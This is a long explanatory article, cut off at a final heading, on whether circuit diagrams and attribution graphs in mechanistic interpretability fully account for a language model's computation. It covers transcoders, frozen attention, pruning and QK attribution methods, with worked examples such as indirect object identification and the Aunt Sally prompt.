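# Do circuit diagrams of language models account for all the computation?

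## What is a circuit diagram of a language model, and what would make it complete?

A circuit diagram of a language model is a graph that explains one of the model's behaviours using a small subset of its parts and the influences between them. These diagrams are the typical product of mechanistic interpretability research on language models, a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. A diagram of how a model picks the right name to end a sentence might have a couple of dozen nodes representing parts of the network, with arrows showing how one part influences another.

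Even a small language model has over a hundred million parameters, so a circuit diagram deliberately leaves almost everything out. The worry is that some of the omitted parts contribute to the computation. To see where that could happen, we need to know what the model's parts are and how researchers choose which ones to draw.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The model then converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives that token of coming next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the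 research on circuits, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

Much of the vocabulary for these parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small transformers done at the AI company Anthropic. Its central object is the residual stream, the vector at each token position that sums the token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention heads and MLP layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through it.

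An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. For position $i$ and every position $j$ up to and including it, the head computes an attention score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that produce a "query" from the position doing the looking and a "key" from the position it might look at. (In practice the model also divides by a constant.) A function called softmax then turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. Finally the head writes

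$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

into the stream at position $i$, with two more learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, fixing what it carries over. The query-key half is the QK circuit and the output-value half is the OV circuit. The two halves differ mathematically in a way that matters for everything later. Once the pattern is given, the OV circuit is linear: double $x_j$ and its contribution doubles. The QK circuit multiplies two parts of the stream together and then applies softmax, in which a larger weight for one position means smaller weights for the others.

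An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to compute a value for each neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and projects the results back into the stream. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because the function is nonlinear, the effect of one input on a neuron's output depends on the neuron's other inputs. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

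The model also normalises the stream's vector each time a layer reads it. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is a fixed linear operation (plus a constant), which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring matrices. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a component that writes something large shrinks every other component's contribution as the next layer reads it.

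### Features, and why neurons are poor units

The idea of a circuit began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, that stands for one understandable thing, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, they could trace how simpler line and curve detectors feed into curve detectors, which then feed into circle and spiral detectors. They called their claims "deliberately speculative" and thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might turn out to be false.

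They also reported the main obstacle, which is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections and can't be read as a single influence. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by spreading each feature over many neurons. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activity along one registers faintly along others, an unwanted effect called interference.

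Researchers now try to undo superposition by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a vector of the model's activations through a much wider layer, under a penalty that keeps all but a few of that layer's units inactive on any given input. These units serve as the features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. A transcoder is also wide and sparsely active, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace a step of the computation instead of only breaking up the contents of a vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of several MLP layers.

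### Two kinds of diagram

The first circuits found in language models were coarser than those Olah and colleagues had in mind. The nodes of these component circuits are whole attention heads and MLP layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives what is close to a standard definition: a circuit is the smallest subgraph of the model's computation whose behaviour on a task is faithful to that of the whole model. A task consists of a set of paired prompts and a numerical measure of success. For subject-verb agreement, a pair might be "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and the measure might be the probability of "are" minus that of "is". A circuit is faithful if replacing all activations outside it with those from the other prompt hardly changes the measure.

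Whole heads and MLP layers are crude units because each plays many unrelated roles across different texts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to features in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and drew attribution graphs, each for a single prompt. The nodes in these graphs are active features, and each arrow is labelled with the linear contribution of one feature to another.

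The two kinds differ in scope as well as in level of detail. A component circuit is meant to cover a whole family of prompts. An attribution graph is closer to an execution trace, according to an overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y.

### A worked example: who got the drink?

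The best-known component circuit, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), is for a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". A simple rule that works is to discard any name that occurs twice and say the one that is left. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

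To find out which heads are responsible, Wang and colleagues used patching: they replaced an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on another prompt. Here the other prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. Patching comes in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts one part of it; if performance falls, the model was relying on that part. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one part to its clean value; if performance recovers, that part carries enough information to help by itself. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the two measurements as

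$$\text{noising: } Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{denoising: } Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'),$$

where $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, $M$ the part in question and $Y$ the measure of success. The two look like mirror images, but they need not agree, and the gap between them is an interaction effect.

Ordinary patching shows that a head matters, but not which later part it matters to. To find the arrows, Wang and colleagues used a variant they call path patching, which confines the change to the direct routes from one head to a chosen receiver and holds all the other heads at their original outputs. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the three heads that pushed the logits most strongly towards "Mary", then four others that shaped the queries of those three, and so on down to the early layers. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

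| Group | Heads | Role in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
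| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend like the name movers but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the regular name movers are out of action |

The "S" stands for subject. Wang and colleagues call one duplicate-token head and two induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are so diffuse. Elsewhere, induction heads continue repeated sequences (after A, B, and then A again, they attend to B and raise its logit), but in this circuit their output marks where the repeated name stood. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this.

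The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output is fixed at its average over sentences with unrelated names. But all the MLP layers and normalisation steps were still running, so this figure doesn't measure what the heads can do alone. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer do the task when they removed all the layers after the first together. Path patching also lets the MLP layers between two heads recompute, so the arrows in the diagram include whatever those layers contribute without showing it.

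### Two working assumptions

Additivity is the assumption that the parts act largely independently, so that the effect of several parts is roughly the sum of their separate effects. This is partly true. Elhage and colleagues show algebraically that the heads in a layer run in parallel and that their outputs add exactly in the residual stream. But that sum affects the answer through the softmax of later heads, the nonlinear functions of later MLP layers and the normalisation divisor. None of these preserves sums, so the heads' effects on the answer need not add.

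Researchers assume additivity mostly because testing for interactions would take so many experiments. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP layers and other nodes, by Hanna and colleagues' count. Testing each one is slow but possible. Testing every pair would take about 528 million experiments, and testing larger groups would take even more. The common practice is therefore to score connections one by one and build the circuit from the scores. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that this may be less accurate than a search that accounts for the connections it has already removed. Vig and colleagues, who brought this style of causal analysis to language models in 2020, also assumed that there was no interaction. Their data gave some support for this assumption, since noising and denoising nearly agreed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute that agreement to the use of prompts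 that differed by a single pronoun, which left little room for interaction to show.

Additivity can also hold approximately when tested. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues scrambled or inverted each signal and found that the logit difference was close to a weighted sum, 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Both signals are carried by the same group of heads, so this result doesn't show whether the effects of separate components add.

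The other assumption is that the influences that matter run through attention patterns taken as given and through explicit units that replace the MLP layers. It comes from a thought experiment in Elhage and colleagues: run a model once and record all its attention patterns, then run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a one-layer, attention-only model, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so one can read off exactly how much each token contributed. Ameisen and colleagues extend this to full-sized models by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors and using the transcoder's features to bridge the MLP nonlinearities. In the resulting network, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. Attribution needs this linearity because a sum divides into its terms in only one way, while for a general nonlinear function there is no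 unique answer to how much each input contributed.

Frozen attention patterns don't change when their inputs do, so an attribution graph drawn this way accounts for the information that moves from one token to another, but not for why the model moved it. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act by changing the name movers' queries, and therefore where the name movers attend. This influence is one of the main arrows in Wang and colleagues' diagram, but it would not appear in a graph with frozen attention patterns. Component circuits can include influences on attention, but they have tended to lack detail about the MLP layers, which Hanna and colleagues treat as single nodes and Wang and colleagues leave out of the circuit.

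Almost nobody in this literature claims that either assumption is true of language models. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called that "a major weakness of our work". Ameisen and colleagues list missing attention circuits among the limitations of their method. The greater risk is in how people use the finished diagrams, which look the same whether or not the assumptions held for a given prompt.

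### Three senses of "complete"

The claim that a diagram accounts for all of a model's computation can mean at least three things. The easiest to satisfy is that the terms in the diagram add up to the model's actual output. Attribution graphs achieve this by construction. Wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP layer's output, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as an error node, which has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones and no interpretation. With the errors included and the attention patterns frozen, the activations and logits match the original model exactly on the prompt the graph describes, and they would still match if the transcoder had learned nothing and the error nodes supplied the MLP layers' entire output.

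A more demanding sense of completeness requires the influence to come from interpretable nodes. For example, if the input to a feature totals 10, with 6 from features with clear meanings and 4 from error nodes, the diagram accounts for all of the input but explains only 60% of it. Lindsey and colleagues use a similar measure, the replacement score, to compare transcoders, and they report that error nodes in many graphs are so prevalent that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits. Component circuits have no error nodes, so their nearest equivalent measure is faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is removed, such as the 87% for IOI.

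The most demanding sense is that the diagram predicts what happens when someone interferes with the model. A diagram can do well on faithfulness and still fail here. Wang and colleagues give a toy case: a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A diagram of just one of them is perfectly faithful. It also implies that destroying that circuit would destroy the behaviour, which is false, because the other one carries on. They therefore require that circuit and model stay alike under damage. If $F$ measures performance, $M$ is the whole model and $C$ the circuit, then for every set $K$ of parts of the circuit,

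$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. They call this completeness; "circuit completeness" is a safer name, since attribution graphs have a completeness score that measures something else. Nobody can check it exhaustively even for IOI, as 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled.

For attribution graphs, the corresponding property is mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the replacement model reaches the same outputs as the original by the same steps. An exact match on one prompt does not guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare their error-corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it farther away. To test how far the match extends, they shifted the original model's activations along a feature's direction and compared the resulting changes in other features and in the output with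 those the graph implied. Across prompts, the changes were generally of the kind the graphs implied, with some deviations.

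## How is an attribution graph drawn, and what does it hold fixed?

An attribution graph depicts a substitute network that researchers build from the original model for a single prompt, rather than the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, substitute it for the MLP layers, freeze the remaining nonlinear steps between features, compute the edges, and prune the graph. In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG".

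### Training the transcoder

The transcoder has a set of features for each MLP layer. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream as it enters MLP layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ for that layer's output. The features at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. Each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the stream that the feature responds to. The transcoder's estimate of an MLP layer's output sums contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

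$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

A feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features. Since tanh levels off at 1, any strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, so the second term is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

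Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Haiku. They estimate that training a 5-million-feature transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip.

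Attribution graphs use transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders because autoencoders leave the MLP layers in place, so the effect of one feature on a later one would still pass through a nonlinear step. The transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that each feature can write to several layers, because models often repeat and amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapses into features at layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a missing feature. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents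 the model's steps.

### Freezing the model on one prompt

Once the transcoder is trained, one can run the model with each MLP layer's output replaced by the output of the features. This replacement model still computes attention and normalisation as usual. It only roughly reproduces the original model, partly because an error in one layer distorts the input to the next. The best version for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts.

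Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy of the model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold them fixed at those values in the copy. They also add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, so the copy's activations and logits equal the original's.

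To see why the edges are now linear, follow one feature's output forward. Its decoder vectors add into the residual stream. An attention head multiplies what it finds there by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight. Normalisation divides by a fixed number. The next feature's encoder vector then takes a weighted sum. All of these operations are linear, so the whole route is linear. An MLP layer would spoil this, but the transcoder's features have taken the MLP layers' place, and each route stops when it reaches a feature. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. It follows that the input to a feature $t$, before the threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

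$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where the sources $s$ are earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.

Before *Circuit Tracing*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues' *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already combined transcoders with fixed attention in GPT-2 small. The result was a strictly linear graph with a nonlinear gate inside each node. They called the error terms "uninterpretable leaf nodes".

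An attribution graph holds fixed three quantities that vary from prompt to prompt: where each head attends, the normalisation scale and the transcoder's errors. Changing an earlier feature could alter all three, but the graph keeps their original values.

### One edge in numbers

The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

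The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums the contributions of every route from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Each head along a route scales the contribution by its attention weight and transforms it through its OV circuit.

Take a source feature at an earlier token with an activation of 2, and suppose that a single head connects it to the target. Pass the source's decoder vector through the head's OV circuit and measure how well the result lines up with the target's encoder vector. Call this the OV overlap and suppose that it is 1.5. If the head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.88, the edge is

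$$2 \times 1.5 \times 0.88 = 2.64 .$$

The graph reports 2.64 and treats the 0.88 as given. It contains no account of why the weight was 0.88 and not 0.1.

This matters when someone uses the graph to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a second feature at the same position has an activation of 1 and an OV overlap of 4, which gives it an edge of 3.52. Together the two features supply 6.16. According to the graph, removing the first feature would lower the target's input by 2.64. But suppose the head attended to that position largely because the first feature was active there, and without it the attention weight falls to 0.5. The second feature then supplies only 2.00, and the target's input falls by 4.16 (if nothing at the other positions makes up for it). The extra 1.52 comes from the first feature's effect on attention, which has no arrow in the graph.

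Something like this may have happened in the acronym example, where the word "National" has very little influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns, which would make sense because the model has to account for the N already in the prompt.

Their checks on the graphs also miss effects that work by changing attention, because when they suppress a group of features in the original model to test a graph, they keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run. They also point out that with attention frozen, the experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because it measures the same linear effect that the edge was computed from. Indirect effects are more informative. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the experiment can test whether suppressing A also lowers C.

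### Why an exact sum is not yet an explanation

It is easy to match a function exactly at one point. For example, if we freeze the first factor of $x \times x$ at 3, we get $3x$, which is linear and gives the right answer, 9, at $x = 3$. At $x = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16, because freezing the factor changes how the result depends on $x$.

The same method works on whole language models. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* (2025) treats every operation in a model as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. Freezing these matrices for a given prompt turns the entire model into a linear system that reproduces its output to within a relative error of $10^{-13}$. This requires no additional training and therefore uses no learned features. So an attribution graph's numbers add up because of the freezing and the error terms.

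The training objective doesn't guarantee that the graph follows the model's own steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original model's. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by requiring the transcoder to match every layer's output instead of only the final one. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, argues that if the model computes something in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers' outputs using features from the first layer alone, and the sparsity term rewards it for leaving out the features in the middle. The graph then shows one step where the model took two, even if the reconstruction is perfect. Its writers were still adding case studies to support the claim, but the argument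 follows from the form of the loss, and the Copenhagen example also supports it.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze parts of the model's computation mainly because this makes attribution well defined. It also splits the problem into two easier ones: explaining the behaviour given the attention patterns, then explaining the patterns. Their method handles only the first, and they mostly chose case studies in which attention was not the interesting part. They say that on many other prompts, the lack of an explanation for the attention patterns makes the graphs "essentially useless".

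### What pruning throws away

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through other nodes.

The calculation starts by replacing every edge with its absolute value and rescaling each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$ (a different object from the individual edges above). Its square contains the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of all three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence of each node on each other node is

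$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output tokens, with each token weighted by its probability, and keeps the top nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for the edges between them, keeping enough to account for 98% of the total influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the graphs manageable for a person.

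The paper gives results at four settings for another acronym prompt. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph traces to features and tokens, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17. It removes many weak influences that each look negligible but together are not. A node's remaining incoming edges also no longer sum to its input; that sum is exact only in the full graph, not in the pruned one people read. Because the ranking uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other out both count as highly influential.

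The diagrams in published case studies are even smaller. Researchers merge features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand (three different features for the word "Digital", for example) and draw only the parts they find noteworthy. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

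Ge and colleagues prune weak nodes during the backward pass that computes the attributions, so earlier nodes get no credit for influence that runs through an already pruned node. On 20 prompts from the indirect object task, this recovered more of the correct logit than pruning afterwards.

### circuit-tracer and later versions

Most researchers outside Anthropic draw these graphs with an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. The user supplies a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. The library picks the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability, and works backwards from them. Freezing makes this faster because one backward pass through a linear network gives all of a target's incoming edges at once. Earlier methods removed features one at a time and reran the model for each. The library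 then prunes the graph, displays it, and lets the user change features and see the effect on the output. The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without programming, and Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made there.

Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their original value, the top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is decent evidence that the intermediate step is real, but the intervention was much stronger than switching the Texas features off. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly strong interventions, and they suspect that changing the features affects only part of the mechanism.

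The library originally handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion. The transcoders for the largest, Gemma 3 27B, come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models.

Later implementations mostly change the transcoder and keep the same quantities frozen. Lindsey and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 and found that cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones of the same size, though not dramatically, and that the choice of activation function mattered little. They also found it better to train transcoders with 5 to 10 times more active features than the final graph should have, then prune. Findings differ on skip connections, which add a plain linear route from a transcoder's input to its output. Lindsey and colleagues saw no clear gain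 from them in GPT-2 graphs but some gain in a Llama model, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls them "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for this kind of analysis. Skip connections also complicate the error calculation. Release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains circuit-tracer, describe a bug in which the library ignored the skip connection when it computed the errors, and so drew error nodes that were too large.

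Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also accepts images. They kept the edge formula, the error nodes and the frozen attention and normalisation. They switched to per-layer transcoders with exactly 48 active features each, and they prune any edge below a fixed size instead of ranking edges by influence on the output. That rule is simpler, but it can keep a large edge into a feature that hardly affects the answer and drop a small edge into a feature that determines it. They also ran their interventions on the model with the transcoders in place, so the results are weaker evidence about the original model.

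## Why did the model attend where it did?

Because attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, some of them explain almost nothing. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) revisits two such failures from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" to the output "Sally". This shows that the model took the name from where it occurred earlier, but not why it attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

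The second failure occurs on the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end? (A) 1776 (B) 1945 (C) 1865". The model answers "B", and the graph has a direct edge from "B" features on that option's label to the output. If the model had chosen C, the graph would presumably have looked the same with a different letter. Any information the model has about the war influenced the answer through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

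To fix this problem, Kamath and colleagues split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features and measure how much each edge in the graph depends on each head.

### Splitting the score into pairs of features

A head's attention score for query position $i$ and key position $j$ is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either residual stream vector as long as the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream turns each vector into a sum of active features, a constant bias $b$ and an error:

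$$x_i = \sum_f a_f v_f + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g a'_g v_g + b + e_j .$$

Here $a_f$ and $a'_g$ are the features' activations at the two positions, and $v_f$ and $v_g$ are their directions. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a'_g\, \big(v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g\big) \;+\; \text{terms with } b \;+\; \text{terms with } e_i \text{ or } e_j .$$

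Each term in the double sum, called a QK attribution, is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. For example, if the query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature has an activation of 3, and $v_f^\top W_{QK} v_g$ is 0.5, then the pair adds 3 to the score. Other pairs subtract from it. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, so researchers sort them by size and read the top of the list.

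As in the original graphs, the terms add up exactly only because the errors are included.

The example also shows why crediting single features can be misleading. The query and key features contribute 3 to the score only as a pair, so removing either one lowers the score by 3, and removing both also lowers it by 3, not 6.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already applied this expansion to a model trained to play the board game Othello. Kamath and colleagues added a way to connect the expansion to an attribution graph.

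### Finding the heads behind an edge

Knowing the reasons for a head's scores only helps if we also know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder-based graph, an edge sums every route from one feature to another, and a route can pass through several heads in a row. Suppose five layers of 12 heads lie between two features. At each layer, the information can go through any of the 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are $13^5$, or about 371,000, routes, even before counting the token positions each route could pass through. Computing the total takes little compute because everything is linear, but splitting it up by route takes a lot.

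Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer. They train an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can involve a chain of heads. An edge then has three parts: one that goes through attention, one that goes through the MLP layer, and one that runs straight along the residual stream. The attention part, for a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, is

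$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts},$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives the source's position when it attends from the target's position. Each term in this sum is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. A researcher who wants to understand an edge looks up the heads with the largest loadings and then reads the QK attributions of those heads.

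The version Kamath and colleagues settled on explains attention better than the original graphs but MLP layers worse, because its residual stream autoencoders, unlike transcoders, leave the MLP layers in place. The MLP part of an edge therefore has to come from a gradient, the slope of the layer's response at its values on this prompt. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only very close to the prompt. They also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and give the attention layers learned features of their own, but in both, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

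### Aunts and opposites

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries the edge from the first "Sally" to the output. Their QK attributions suggest that they follow two overlapping rules, attending to any name and attending especially to the name of an aunt or uncle. The second rule requires information that "Sally" is an aunt's name, which another set of heads supplies by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt". In these heads, "first name" features on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. Together these steps amount to induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence.

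To test this account, Kamath and colleagues steered the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", which means they artificially raised or lowered them. They did this only where the heads' QK circuits read the features, so the information that the heads copied stayed the same. When they suppressed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Unlike the earlier checks on attribution graphs, this experiment let the attention patterns change, so it can count as evidence about why the heads attend where they do.

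They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough. They attribute this to self-repair, in which one head stops attending to "Sally" and a later head that had ignored the word begins to attend to it. Intervening on only the heads with the largest loadings could therefore fail even if the diagram correctly describes what those heads do.

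A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows how much a simple circuit diagram can leave out. When the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model answers "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match "token after Mary" features on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides independently match each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a "dramatic oversimplification", and they saw several other kinds of match contributing.

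Kamath and colleagues also revisited a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (big). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, but nothing that explained the reversal. The new method traces these edges to a limited set of heads, whose scores depend partly on "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed those features, the model began predicting near-synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

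### Do models mark the correct answer?

For the World War II question, the heads that carry the edge to "B" respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from pairing this feature with the query-side bias. The bias is present for every query, so these heads always have some tendency to attend to correct answers. Another part of the score comes from pairing the feature with query features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. In perturbation tests, Kamath and colleagues lowered the "correct answer" features on option B and raised them on A or C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism.

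The forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* disputes that this could be the main mechanism in general. A language model processes text from left to right, so when the options come before the question, nothing on an option's own tokens can mark it as correct. The post's experiments used three combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question type, each with at least 90% accuracy whether the options or the question came first. The heads that contributed most directly to the right answer were nearly the same in both orders. Since "correct answer" features cannot explain how these heads find the answer when the options come first, perhaps they don't explain it when the question comes first either.

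This is a good argument against a single universal mechanism, but a weaker one against the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same head can respond to different features on different prompts, so a shared list of heads doesn't establish a shared reason for attending, and the post concedes that one set of heads could serve both mechanisms. Later work on Haiku supports this view. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, to examine what an answer-selection head does across ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to attend more generally to content that the model had marked as relevant, using different features for multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue. They suspect that this is one general behaviour but are "not fully convinced", since they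 examined only a handful of examples.

### When attention does the computing

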